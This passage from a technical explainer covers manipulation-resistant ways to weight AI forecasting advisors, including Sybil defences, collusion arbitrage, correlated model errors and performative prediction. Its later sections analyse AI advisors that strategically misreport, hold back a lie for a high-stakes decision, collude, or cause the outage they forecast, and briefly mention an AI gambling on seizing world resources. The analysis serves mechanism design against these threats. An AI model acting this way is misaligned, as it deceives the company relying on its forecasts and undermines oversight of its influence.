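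DSybil's main idea is to raise trust only when it is needed. If voters whom the user already trusts give enough support to good items, nobody's trust rises, not even that of honest voters who were right. Without this rule, fake accounts could easily earn trust by voting for items that everyone already knows are good, then use it later. WSU has a mild version of the same protection. When all advisors do equally well on an easy question, their relative losses are zero and their weights don't change.

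Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, with an average of 1,239 honest voters per item and up to 10 billion fake ones. About 12% of its recommendations were bad. This fell to about 6% if the user had already been using DSybil for a day when the attack began, and to about 4% after a month of use. If the site made each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week, an attacker would need a million hijacked computers to exceed 10 billion fake voters.

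This is consistent with Resnick and Sami's result. DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities over time, but its loss depends on how many vote on one item, so the site still needs to limit that number. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to forecasts, because DSybil only handles items that are good or bad. Yu and colleagues say that it cannot yet handle finer ratings such as five stars. It would be more useful to a company that asks its advisors which supplier to try than to one that asks them for the probability of an outage.

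### Christiano's protocol

Companies could learn about advisors faster by sharing their experiences, but some of the companies might be fake too. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies a community where anyone may be dishonest. In each round, two of its N users get the chance to deal with each other. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only its own. One side can also be a passive resource, such as a film or a merchant, and an AI advisor could fill that role.

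The protocol keeps, for every pair of users, the probability that they will deal with each other when they meet. All the probabilities start at 1, so users trust everyone at first. After each round, a learning algorithm lowers some probabilities and raises others, according to which changes would have increased past payoffs.

Take any group of users that follow the protocol, and compare their total payoff with what they would have earned by dealing only with one another. After T rounds, the expected shortfall is at most of order

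ρ(NT²)^(1/3),

however the other users behave. Writing k for T/N, the number of rounds per user, this means that each dishonest user costs the honest ones at most an amount of order ρk^(2/3). With eight times as many rounds, that cost is four times as high, so the cost per round is halved. Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee a cost below the order of ρ√k per dishonest user.

A thousand fake accounts therefore cost about a thousand times as much as one, but they barely raise WSU's regret bound because one outcome tests every advisor on the panel at once. In Christiano's setting, each round tests only one pair, and honest users have to bear losses to get evidence against each dishonest user.

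The guarantee holds for every honest group at the same time, an advantage WSU lacks. Hospitals and law firms could use one system, and each group would do nearly as well as if it had known from the start which advisors suited it.

Christiano assumes verifiable identities, but digital signatures are enough to meet this requirement. Users only need to be recognizable from one round to the next, and one party may still hold many accounts. Two other limitations are more serious. The protocol only accepts or rejects dealings that somebody else proposes, so it doesn't find the best advisor among hundreds. It also doesn't guarantee that following it is in honest users' interest. A company might do better by misreporting its experience with an advisor, for instance to keep a good one to itself.

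### Entry rules for AI advisors

All of these methods work better if the company limits the number of fake accounts. Prost (2026) reviews the theory on this in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. Douceur showed that Sybil attacks can't realistically be prevented without a central authority that vouches for identities. Friedman and Resnick showed that when people can easily get new names, everyone has to distrust newcomers, which is wasteful because most of them may be honest. One solution they found is to give everyone a single free name that they can't replace.

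A company with a panel of advisors is in a better position than an open network because it can act as the central authority itself. But since its legitimate advisors are AI systems, it can't use websites' tests for keeping out bots, such as picture puzzles or proof that a living person owns the account.

**Deposits.** The company can make each advisor's starting weight proportional to its deposit. An attacker then gains nothing by opening more accounts, because doing so only splits its deposit among them. If four honest advisors have each deposited $1,000, an attacker that wants 80% of the starting weight must deposit $16,000, whether it uses one account or sixteen. Numerai's stakes serve a similar purpose.

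The deposit makes influence expensive to acquire but not to abuse. Suppose the company applies WSU to the deposits with η = 0.1. The honest advisors report 0.8, the attacker reports 0, and an outage follows. The attacker loses $307 after moving the forecast from 0.8 to 0.16. The deposit can also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because a small firm with an excellent model but little money starts with little influence, while a rich firm can buy a lot. Prost makes the same criticism of Steemit, a social network where the influence of a vote grows with the voter's stake.

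**Zero starting weight.** A company could instead give newcomers no weight until they have proved themselves. WSU can't do this on its own because it updates weights by multiplying them, so a weight of zero stays at zero. The company has to score newcomers for a trial period without using their forecasts, then give some weight to those that pass.

A long enough trial keeps out lucky guessers but not duplicates, since sixteen copies of a competent model will all pass. The company can fix the total weight that newcomers receive, for example by letting everyone who passes in the same month share 5%. At η = 0.1, taking that 5% from the existing advisors adds only 0.5 to WSU's regret bound against the best of them, no matter how many accounts share it.

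Sharing the 5% with fake identities slows honest newcomers. Suppose a newcomer's loss is 0.2 below the weighted average on every question. If it gets the whole 5%, it needs about 70 questions to reach a weight of 20%. If it shares with 16 copies, it starts at 0.3% and needs about 213. For a company with one question a week, that takes about 16 months in the first case and four years in the second, on top of the trial.

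Prost's own design, which nobody has built, combines a trial period with vouching, in which existing members risk their reputation for a newcomer. Vouching would favor newcomers with connections. The design also rates each account by the weakest of several signals, so an attacker has to fake all of them. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities lost rank unless they were small, but the ranking of honest accounts by quality also became less accurate.

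**One stake per provider.** The company can give each provider a single starting weight and let it divide that weight among its models. Under WSU, the provider gains nothing by dividing its weight, and weight moves toward its better models over later questions. Under WALLA, the company would add up a provider's wagers before calculating the charge. Of the three rules, this one does the least harm to newcomers with little money or no track record, since they can start with as much weight as anyone else.

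But the company has to find out who owns what. Ownership checks take time, shell companies can defeat them, and some honest providers will not want to disclose their owners or customers. A provider with three models built in quite different ways gets no more weight than a provider with one. Firms that build their advisors on another firm's model are harder to classify. If the company counts such a firm together with its supplier, the firm has to share a weight with a business it doesn't control. If the company counts them separately, the supplier's errors enter the forecast twice. Even perfect knowledge of ownership does not stop separate providers from coordinating their reports.

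## How to limit risk-free profits and collusion

When A, B and C staked their whole weights under the WSWM, B's weight rose from 0.3 to 0.321 whether or not there was an outage. B could have earned that without knowing anything about software, just by reporting the average of what the others said.

### What a copier earns

For any reports with weighted average p̄, and any outcome r,

Σⱼ πⱼ(pⱼ − r)² = (p̄ − r)² + Σⱼ πⱼ(pⱼ − p̄)².

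The left side is the average loss. The first term on the right is the loss of an advisor that reports p̄. The second is the weighted variance of the reports, V, which measures how much the advisors disagree and doesn't depend on the outcome. An advisor that reports p̄ therefore beats the average loss by exactly V every time, and the WSWM pays it

stake × V.

Here V is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.07, and 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021.

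To match p̄, B reports the stake-weighted average of A's and C's reports, which is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. B doesn't have to be exact. By the limits Chen and colleagues derived, it can't lose with any report between 0.490 and 0.678. They point out that an advisor in a one-shot wager can't know the others' average. That is less reassuring with AI advisors, because B may be able to estimate the average closely enough by querying the commercial models its rivals are built on.

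The payment is not unreasonable, since an average of forecasts tends to beat the forecasts that go into it, and copying doesn't change the pooled forecast. But B gains influence it can use later, while the advisors that did the research lose influence. If A and C kept disagreeing this much and neither gained on the other, WSU with η = 0.1 would raise B's weight from 0.3 to 0.6 in about 125 questions. B would then have a spotless record and could move the forecast twice as far as before.

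### Taking the sure gain away

Chen and colleagues' no-arbitrage mechanism changes what each advisor has to beat. The WSWM compares an advisor's score with the average of the others' scores. The new mechanism compares it with the score of the others' average report, p̄₋ᵢ, so the net gain becomes

mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M) × (loss of p̄₋ᵢ − loss of pᵢ).

A copier now only matches its benchmark and earns nothing.

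| Net gain | WSWM, outage | WSWM, no outage | No-arbitrage, outage | No-arbitrage, no outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.095 | −0.105 | 0.080 | −0.120 |
| B | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.116 | 0.084 | −0.1175 | 0.0825 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

In effect, the company charges each advisor whatever a copier in its place could have earned for certain. An advisor's report doesn't affect its own charge, so honest reporting remains optimal. Honest advisors still never expect to lose, and splitting a stake gains nothing.

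The mechanism gives up two properties. One is normality, which WALLA II also lacks because it uses the same kind of benchmark.

The other is exact budget balance, which is awkward when the stakes are weights. After this question, the weights sum to 0.9625. Dividing each weight by that total would again give advisors a reason to exaggerate, because the charges grow with disagreement and a smaller total makes everyone's share larger. The company would do better to keep the remaining 0.0375 as its own stake and bet it on a base rate. Another version in the same paper charges nothing when every advisor leaned toward the outcome that occurred.

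The mechanism stops a lone copier but not a colluding pair. If A and C both report 0.6, all three reports are the same and nobody pays anything. If A and C had reported honestly, they would have lost a combined 0.0375 in either outcome, so colluding saves them that amount for certain.

### How a group shares a sure profit

The same thing happens when the company pays each advisor its own score. Suppose it pays $100 times the Brier score to two advisors, who believe the probability of an outage is 0.2 and 0.8. If both report honestly, one earns $36 and the other $96, for a total of $132 whether or not there is an outage. If they agree to report 0.5, each earns $75, for a total of $150. They can then split the extra $18 so that each ends up with $9 more than it would have earned by reporting honestly. After an outage, for example, the first pays the second $30, leaving them with $45 and $105.

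*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this weakness whenever the members of a group disagree. Under the Brier score, the group's extra profit is the sum of the squared distances between the members' beliefs and their average. Advisors that believed 0.4 and 0.6 would share only $2, a ninth as much. Other rules require a different middle value. Under the spherical score, two advisors that believe 0.1 and 0.4 always gain by both reporting 0.275, but not always by both reporting their average, 0.25.

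Under the WSWM the profit comes from the advisors outside the group. If the group holds a share W of the stakes and its members all report their weighted average q, its sure gain is

(1 − W) × Σ πᵢ(pᵢ − q)²,

summed over the members. For A and C that is 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021, exactly what B was taking from them. A group of everyone gains nothing, because there is nobody left to take it from. On a large panel with equal stakes and similar members, the total gain is greatest when the group holds half the stakes.

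Advisors may collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts and pays each forecaster what their own forecast would have earned, but submits the average instead. The portal keeps the difference without knowing anything about the event. A reseller that offers several AI models through one interface is well placed to do this.

If the company scores by squared loss and only wants the weighted average, it may not mind A and C's deal, which leaves the pooled forecast at 0.60. But it can't see that its advisors disagreed or learn which of them was right. It also can't work out their original beliefs from the common report. In the $150 example, the two advisors profit from any common report between 0.417 and 0.583, so a report of 0.55 from both reveals very little about what they believe.

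### Contracts that leave no sure profit

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment could prevent risk-free profit from collusion. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gave the first partial answer. Under its rule, a group's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports. As long as every report stays between ε and 1 − ε, raising the sum lowers the total payment if the event doesn't happen, and reducing the sum lowers the payment if the event does happen, so the group can't change its reports in a way that profits in both outcomes.

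The payments can be far too large or far too small to be practical, though, and no choice of currency unit fixes both problems. The rule raises the distance between the sum of the reports and n/2 to an even power k, which must exceed (n + 2)/(2ε). With five advisors and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k is at least 36. When all five report 0.9, each receives about 190 billion units if the event happens and owes about a trillion if it doesn't. When their reports average 0.52, the payments are around 10⁻³⁴ units.

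Freeman and colleagues' other approach relaxes strict properness. Paying every advisor the score of the median report is safe against collusion, and an advisor never does better by lying. But everyone gets the same payment, so the payments don't distinguish good advisors from bad. Paying advisors for reporting a probability on the correct side of one half is also safe, and they prove that a single scoring rule with more than two possible pairs of payments never is. They combine this payment with a small amount of the median rule, which makes honesty the only undominated report. For a company that wants weights, the combined rule discards most of the record, since advisor A, who reported 0.8, and advisor B, who reported 0.6, would get identical payments after an outage.

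Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, settled the question without restricting the reports. With m advisors and s the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 − 2 × (squared loss), advisor i receives

s(pᵢ) − (m − 1)² s(p̄₋ᵢ) + α × (the average probability the others gave to what happened).

For a yes-or-no event, α must be negative or at least 4(m − 1)². Only the first term depends on the advisor's own report, so the rule is strictly proper. The large multiplier on the second term makes a group's total depend only on the sum of its reports, and the third term ensures that changing this sum lowers the group's total in at least one outcome. With two advisors, the difference between their scores is enough.

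The guarantee covers only risk-free profits, so advisors can still collude to raise their expected payoffs. For example, suppose α = 16 and there are three advisors, two of whom believe the probability is 0.8 while the third reports 0.1. If the two report honestly, each expects a payoff of 6.46. If they agree to report 1, each expects 6.86, though they could end up with less than if they had been honest. Neyman and Roughgarden call this "expected arbitrage" and left open whether a strictly proper rule can avoid it.

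Pairing advisors at random and paying each the difference between its score and its partner's does not prevent arbitrage, although Edwards (2024) claims it does in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*. Averaged over the pairings, this is Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, which Chun and Shachter had already shown to be open to arbitrage. For example, suppose two of four advisors believe 0.2 and 0.8 but both report 0.5. If they are paired with each other, which happens one time in three, they gain nothing. Otherwise, under the Brier score, they receive 0.18 more in total than if they had reported their beliefs, whatever the outcome.

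The contracts that rule out a sure profit can't simply replace WSU. Weights must add up to a fixed total, but the payments from these contracts don't when there are more than two advisors, so the company has to cover any difference from its own budget.

### Collusion to move the forecast

A group of advisors may care more about influencing the number the company acts on than about its payments. Budget balance doesn't prevent the group from lying to change that number, and it makes lying cost a group less than it would cost a single advisor.

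Suppose A and B both believe 0.8 and C reports 0.1, so the honest forecast is 0.66. The company uses WSU with η = 0.1. If A alone reports 0, the forecast falls to 0.26 and A's expected weight drops by 0.016. If A and B both report 0, the forecast falls to 0.02, but their combined expected weight drops by only 0.010. Together they distort the forecast more and lose less weight, because the weight a liar loses goes to the rest of the panel, and most of the panel is now lying. If C also joins, the group loses no weight at all.

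The company can guarantee an outsider by holding some weight itself. If it keeps 0.2 behind its own base rate, and that base rate takes part in the wager, the panel would again lose about 0.010 in this example when all its advisors lie together, which is still a weak deterrent. WSU's regret bound still holds, but if the best advisor is in the colluding group, the benchmark for that bound is corrupt too.

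### Honest advisors that make the same mistakes

Advisors can fail together without colluding, because language models learn from much the same text. Several recent studies have measured how much their errors coincide.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where random guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. A company that keeps only its most accurate advisors should therefore expect their mistakes to overlap more.

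*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These results also support weighting models by track record over counting their votes equally.

The evidence is thinner for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. These are old models, and the figure overstates how much they have in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so all three errors include the unpredictable part of the outcome. If every event had a true probability of 0.5, and two advisors missed it by 0.2 in directions chosen by independent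 coin tosses, their errors would still correlate at 0.86. It is more telling that all three models overstated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

To see what this does to a pool, give each of n advisors the same error variance and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. Averaging them reduces the variance only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisors would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine models that acted as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. If nine forecasters were typically off by 0.2 and their errors were this correlated, their average would be off by about 0.14, compared with 0.07 if they were independent. Adding more advisors of the same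 kind could never make them worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Pairwise correlations can also make a panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that all of them failed on some open-ended mathematics and coding problems. Pairwise correlations understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. No rule for choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those problems, however good its weights. On multiple-choice tests, the models almost never all failed the same question.

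WSU does not correct for shared error, and over time it can make the problem worse. Suppose four advisors always make identical mistakes, with an error variance of 0.04, and a fifth makes independent mistakes with a variance of 0.05. With equal weights, the pool's error variance is 0.8² × 0.04 + 0.2² × 0.05 = 0.0276. But because the fifth advisor is slightly less accurate than the others, it slowly loses weight, and the pool's error variance eventually rises to 0.04, the same as that of any one of the four. The regret bound holds throughout, and the company still does as well as its best advisor, but it loses the reduction in error it gained by combining several.

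### What a company can check

Agreement between advisors' reports is a poor measure of collusion, because good advisors also agree whenever the evidence is clear. On questions with fixed answers, the company can use Kim and colleagues' measure, which counts how often two advisors give the same wrong answer. For probabilities, it can subtract the panel's average from each report and check whether two advisors keep deviating in the same direction. How surprising the outcome was doesn't affect this comparison. However, the deviations must sum to zero, so the baseline on a panel of three is a correlation of about −0.5, which is what independent and equally good advisors would show.

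Small samples are a serious limit. Estimating a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.1 takes roughly 330 questions, or more than six years at one a week. The company could instead give its advisors a large batch of old questions, if it can find some whose answers they haven't already seen.

Deliberate colluders can also hide at little cost. The two advisors that believed 0.2 and 0.8 earned an extra $18 by both reporting 0.5. If they report 0.45 and 0.55, they still earn an extra $17.50, and their reports no longer match. Making coordination difficult, with sealed reports and short deadlines, is more effective than trying to detect it. A company that runs the models on its own machines can also cut off communication between them, which it can't do with outside services.

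Another check for shared errors doesn't require knowing outcomes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A forecasting version could ask advisors for the probability of an outage and the probability of no outage in separate sessions. If two advisors both answer 0.8 and 0.4, they share an error because the probabilities sum to more than 1. But the check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset.

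Gorbett and colleagues also tested the usual advice to mix models from different families, and it helped less than one might hope. If two advisors accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

In one set of tests, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, the rate rose slightly. Improving accuracy matters more, according to the formula. With error rates of 20%, the same cut in ρ lowers the rate of shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing the error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

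Finally, the company can cap the joint weight of models it knows or suspects are related. In the example with five advisors, limiting the four identical ones to a joint weight of 0.55 reduces the pool's error variance to 0.022, close to the best possible. The cap gives the remaining 0.45 to the fifth advisor, whatever its quality, and makes the pool less accurate if that advisor's error variance is above about 0.14. So the company should apply the cap only among advisors that have already shown some skill, not newcomers. It should also cap only the weights used in the pool and leave the underlying weights unchanged, so that the track record keeps accumulating. Even then, an advisor whose group has reached the cap has less to gain from an accurate report.

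A cap also depends on knowing which models are related, and names don't reliably show this. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

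## What happens when an advisor cares about the decision

Every truthfulness theorem so far assumes that advisors want weight or money, and even copiers and colluders do. But an advisor might also want the company to install the update, perhaps because its maker sells the software or because training left it with an unintended goal. Such an advisor can misreport to influence the decision, even if it loses weight as a result.

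### What one lie costs

Take WSU with 10 advisors and 1,000 questions, so that η is about 0.048. One advisor holds a weight of 0.5, and the whole panel knows that the update will cause an outage. The other nine advisors report 1, and this one reports 0. The pooled forecast drops from 1 to 0.5. The liar's loss is 1 and the weighted average loss is 0.5, so its new weight is

0.5 × (1 − 0.048 × 0.5) = 0.488.

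The biggest possible lie has lowered the advisor's weight by 0.012. If its later forecasts have a loss 0.1 below the average, it regains that weight in about five questions. Its weight would fall to 0.25 only after about 23 such lies in a row.

An advisor with weight π that shifts its report by d moves the pooled forecast by πd and expects to lose ηπ(1 − π)d² of its weight. The effect is proportional to d and the expected loss to d², so an advisor with any interest in moving the forecast gains from some small lie. Suppose it values moving the forecast from 1 to 0 as much as it values v units of weight. Its best shift is then v/(2η(1 − π)). At a weight of 0.5, v = 0.01 is enough for a shift of 0.21, and v = 0.048 is enough for a shift of 1, the largest possible. At a weight of 0.9, the best shift for the same v is five times as large, until the report reaches 0 or 1.

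If the company acts on a threshold, an advisor can change a close decision while losing almost no weight. Suppose the company installs the update whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and the forecast would be 0.505 with honest reports. An advisor with a weight of 0.2 can get the update installed by lowering its report by 0.03. Its expected loss is seven millionths of the total weight.

### When one question matters far more than the rest

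WSU's regret bound counts every question equally. Suppose 999 questions have $1,000 at stake each, one has $10 million, and the company's cost is the stake times the loss of its forecast. The lie above raises the loss on one question from 0 to 0.25. That increase is negligible against a regret bound of 96, but on the $10 million question it costs the company $2.5 million, about two and a half times the total at stake on the other 999.

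The company could multiply each loss by the question's stake divided by the largest stake. WSU stays truthful for myopic advisors if the company fixes the stakes before it sees the reports. But this multiplies the loss on an ordinary question by only 0.0001. Even with η at its maximum of 0.5, an advisor whose loss is always 0.1 above average would need about 139,000 ordinary questions to lose half its weight, so the weights would be almost unchanged when the big question arrived. The regret bound becomes about 5.1 times the largest stake, or $51 million, which is more than the $11 million the company has at stake in total. Rescaling works tolerably when the stakes differ moderately. If the big question mattered only ten times as much as the others, η could be about 0.46 and the same advisor would lose half its weight in about 150 questions.

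An advisor that plans to lie only on the one important question has the same record beforehand as an honest advisor, so a cleverer weighting formula wouldn't help much. Low-stakes questions test an advisor's skill, but they provide very little evidence of what it will do when it wants a particular outcome.

### Paying for honesty

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, ask how much money it would take to keep advisors honest when they have a stake in the decision. In their main example, a city sets its flood-barrier budget at $30 million plus $100 million times the average probability of extreme weather that its experts report. The city pays the experts by a proper scoring rule, but some of them also profit from every dollar it spends on the barriers.

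Unless the decision ignores the reports altogether, no finite budget can rule out manipulation. For a decision that rises in a straight line with the average report, the distortion that no mechanism can avoid in the worst case is roughly proportional to

(advisors' total interest ÷ budget) × slope² ÷ number of advisors.

Wüthrich and colleagues' mechanism comes close to this limit by concentrating payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. Suppose each of 100 experts gains 0.05 cents for every dollar the city spends, and the city's budget for payments is $1 million. Under the mechanism's formula, an expert whose belief is below 0.85 does best by overstating it by 0.15, and the city overspends by $15 million.

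The same budget would be enough to keep the experts honest if they had no interest of their own and a construction company with a 5% profit margin wanted to bribe them. The bribe in this model is a share of the city's whole investment, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway, so bribing costs the company more than it brings in. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing honesty despite such bribes takes $100 million with one expert, $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100. An AI system that wants a decision because of its training needs no bribe, so the less favorable result, for experts with their own interest in the decision, applies to it.

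Adding advisors helps only if it doesn't also add interests in the decision. If all the advisors are built on the same model and want the same thing, their total interest grows as fast as their number, which cancels the benefit of adding them. The problem is worse for all-or-nothing decisions, because when the target decision jumps at a threshold, manipulation can shift the outcome by at least a sixteenth of that jump in the worst case, whatever the budget. A company could soften the jump by installing the update on more machines when the forecast risk is lower, but many decisions can't be split this way.

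### Limiting influence

Capping each advisor's weight is cheaper than paying. If no advisor can have a weight above 0.2 on important questions, the liar who would otherwise have a weight of 0.5 can move the forecast by only 0.2. But on a panel of five, a cap of 0.2 gives every advisor equal weight, so the company ignores their track records on the questions where it most wants the best advice. The liar can also still change a close decision by moving the forecast 0.2.

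The company could instead limit an advisor's influence by what is at stake, using the influence limiter with reputations measured in dollars. An advisor that had saved the company $20,000 through better forecasts could then do no more than $20,000 of harm. This solves the problem of the big question, but it leaves even an honest advisor with almost no influence on it. If an honest advisor improved the forecast's loss by 0.02 on each of the $1,000 questions, it would have earned about $20,000 in reputation by the end. On the $10 million question, the company would move its forecast at most 0.2% of the way toward that advisor's report, so it would in effect decide alone.

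The size of the penalty is also limited. If advisors staked their whole weight on every question, the biggest lie would cut the liar's weight from 0.5 to 0.25, instead of to 0.488. Expulsion would remove all its weight, but one bad forecast doesn't prove that an advisor lied. And an advisor that values one decision more than all its future influence will accept even the maximum penalty.

### Does wanting future decisions keep an advisor honest?

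A natural reply is that few advisors care about only one decision. An advisor that wants to sway many decisions should avoid wasting influence it will need later.

Under WSU, the prospect of losing influence gives the advisor only a weak reason to be honest, because the biggest lie loses it just 2.4% of its weight. Even if it never regained that weight, lying would still benefit it unless it expected about 42 later decisions, each as valuable to it as this one. If the company could reliably detect and expel liars, one such decision would be enough to deter the lie. The larger problem is that influence is useful to the advisor only when it lies, unless it happens to like the decisions that accurate forecasts lead to. Wanting to keep its influence therefore gives it a reason to wait and lie about the decision it cares about most.

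How long it waits depends partly on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training models to value each additional dollar less than the last. A risk-neutral AI that gave itself a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources would turn down any sure payment smaller than half of them. An AI with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to that 50% chance of everything. Such an advisor would prefer a steady fee to a single gamble on a big question, provided money can buy what it wants. If it wants the update installed for its own sake, the fee may not tempt it.

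As with the WSWM, though, caution distorts reports. If this AI believes the probability is 0.8 and the company pays it $1,000 times its Brier score, its best report is about 0.56. If its coefficient were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, its best report would be within about 0.0001 of its belief, but the payment needed to outweigh the gamble would rise to about $3.94 million.

### Forecasts for options the company may not choose

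Even an advisor that cares only about its score can have a reason to influence the decision. Suppose the company has to install one of two updates, X or Y, and asks for the probability of an outage with each. The advisor believes 0.3 for X and 0.95 for Y. If it reports these beliefs, the company installs X and the advisor expects a squared loss of 0.21. If it instead reports 0.99 for X, the company installs Y and never finds out that the forecast for X was false. The advisor then expects a loss of only 0.0475, because Y's outage is easy to predict.

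Decision markets, which run one prediction market for each option and then choose the option with the best forecast, have the same flaw. Yiling Chen and co-authors found a remedy in 2011, and *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) also uses it. The company gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the advisor's loss by the probability of the option it chose. The advisor's expected loss is then its loss on X plus its loss on Y, whichever option the company favors, so the advisor can't gain by steering the decision.

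However, the company must act on the result of the random draw, which few companies would accept for a $10 million decision. If it gives the worse option a 1% chance, then once in a hundred decisions it must install an update that it expects to fail. On those occasions it also multiplies the advisor's loss by 100, so WSU would have to learn about 100 times more slowly.

Weighting the losses removes only the interest that the scoring itself created. Monroe and Waggoner also allow for forecasters who have preferences about the outcome. Participants first make forecasts through a wager or a market, then buy votes at a total cost that rises with the square of the number bought. The mechanism picks an option at random, with better odds for options that get more votes. With two options, the shortfall from the best achievable welfare is at most of order T^(−2/5), where T is the total welfare at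 stake divided by the largest value that any participant places on an option. Making T 32 times larger cuts that bound to a quarter. The guarantee is therefore poor for a panel on which one advisor cares intensely, though it is good for a large public with many small interests.

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the random draw by having advisors compete in a zero-sum contest. Suppose two advisors know the same things, and each receives the other's loss minus its own. Steering the company toward the more predictable Y lowers both losses equally, so neither gains. Suppose also that the company chooses the option with the most favorable forecast from either advisor. If one advisor falsely reports 0.99 for X and its rival honestly reports 0.3, the company installs X, and the first advisor's expected loss is higher than its rival's by 0.69², or 0.48. In Hudson's small training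 experiments, zero-sum scoring improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

WSU already provides part of this protection because it compares each advisor's loss with the panel's average. The protection weakens if one advisor knows more about Y than its rivals do, since that advisor can gain a bigger lead when the company chooses Y. It also doesn't protect against an advisor that simply wants Y.

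### Forecasts that change the outcome

An advisor may be able to make its forecast come true. If the company pays A $100 times its Brier score and A reports a 0.8 chance of an outage, A gets $96 if the outage happens and $36 if it doesn't. If A is an AI agent with access to the company's servers, it could gain $60 by causing an outage.

Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied this problem in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). In A's case, the company could fix it by adding a $100 bonus whenever there is no outage. A would then get $136 without an outage and $96 with one, and no report would make an outage profitable. Honest reporting would still be optimal because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. But every advisor that could cause an outage needs the bonus, and Shi and co-authors prove that with n advisors, removing the incentive to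 cause harm can cost on the order of n times as much as an ordinary mechanism.

When the reward is weight, no bonus is possible. To ensure that no advisor gains from an outage, the company could not give any advisor more weight after an outage than without one. Since the weights sum to 1 either way, each weight would then have to be the same in both cases, and the company would learn nothing. Under WSU with η = 0.1, A's weight is 0.5095 after the outage and 0.4895 without one, so A always has a small reason to want the outage it predicted. The practical solution is to keep advisors away from the systems they make forecasts about.

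Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose worried customers react to a forecast of an outage by downloading their data, and the extra traffic makes an outage more likely. If the published forecast is p, let the true probability of an outage be 0.2 + 0.4p. The only accurate forecast is then 1/3. But the advisor's expected squared loss is 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0, so the advisor does best by announcing that an outage is impossible, even though its probability is then 0.2.

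*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors, 2023) shows that when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the highest expected score under a proper scoring rule is generally not accurate. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's effect is limited, some scoring rules can bring that report as close as desired to an accurate one. This is impossible in general when there are more than two possible outcomes.

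Accuracy may not be enough either. Suppose customers stay calm if the forecast is below 0.5, which keeps the probability of an outage at 0.1, but panic if the forecast is higher, which raises that probability to 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate, and both have an expected loss of 0.09. An advisor that wants an outage can therefore choose 0.9 without worsening its expected score, and its record will look perfectly honest. The company can prevent this by keeping the forecast private, but it then has to check that its own reaction doesn't also make the forecast self-fulfilling.

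### Competition between advisors with different goals

If the company can't find an advisor without an agenda, it might still do well with several whose agendas conflict. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this works. Its example is a doctor who consults medical AI models, each of which favors both good treatment and its sponsor's drugs. If every drug maker sponsors a model, the biases cancel in the average.

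The condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisors' goals comes close to the user's. Write u(a, y) for the user's benefit from action a when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for advisor i's, both between 0 and 1. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

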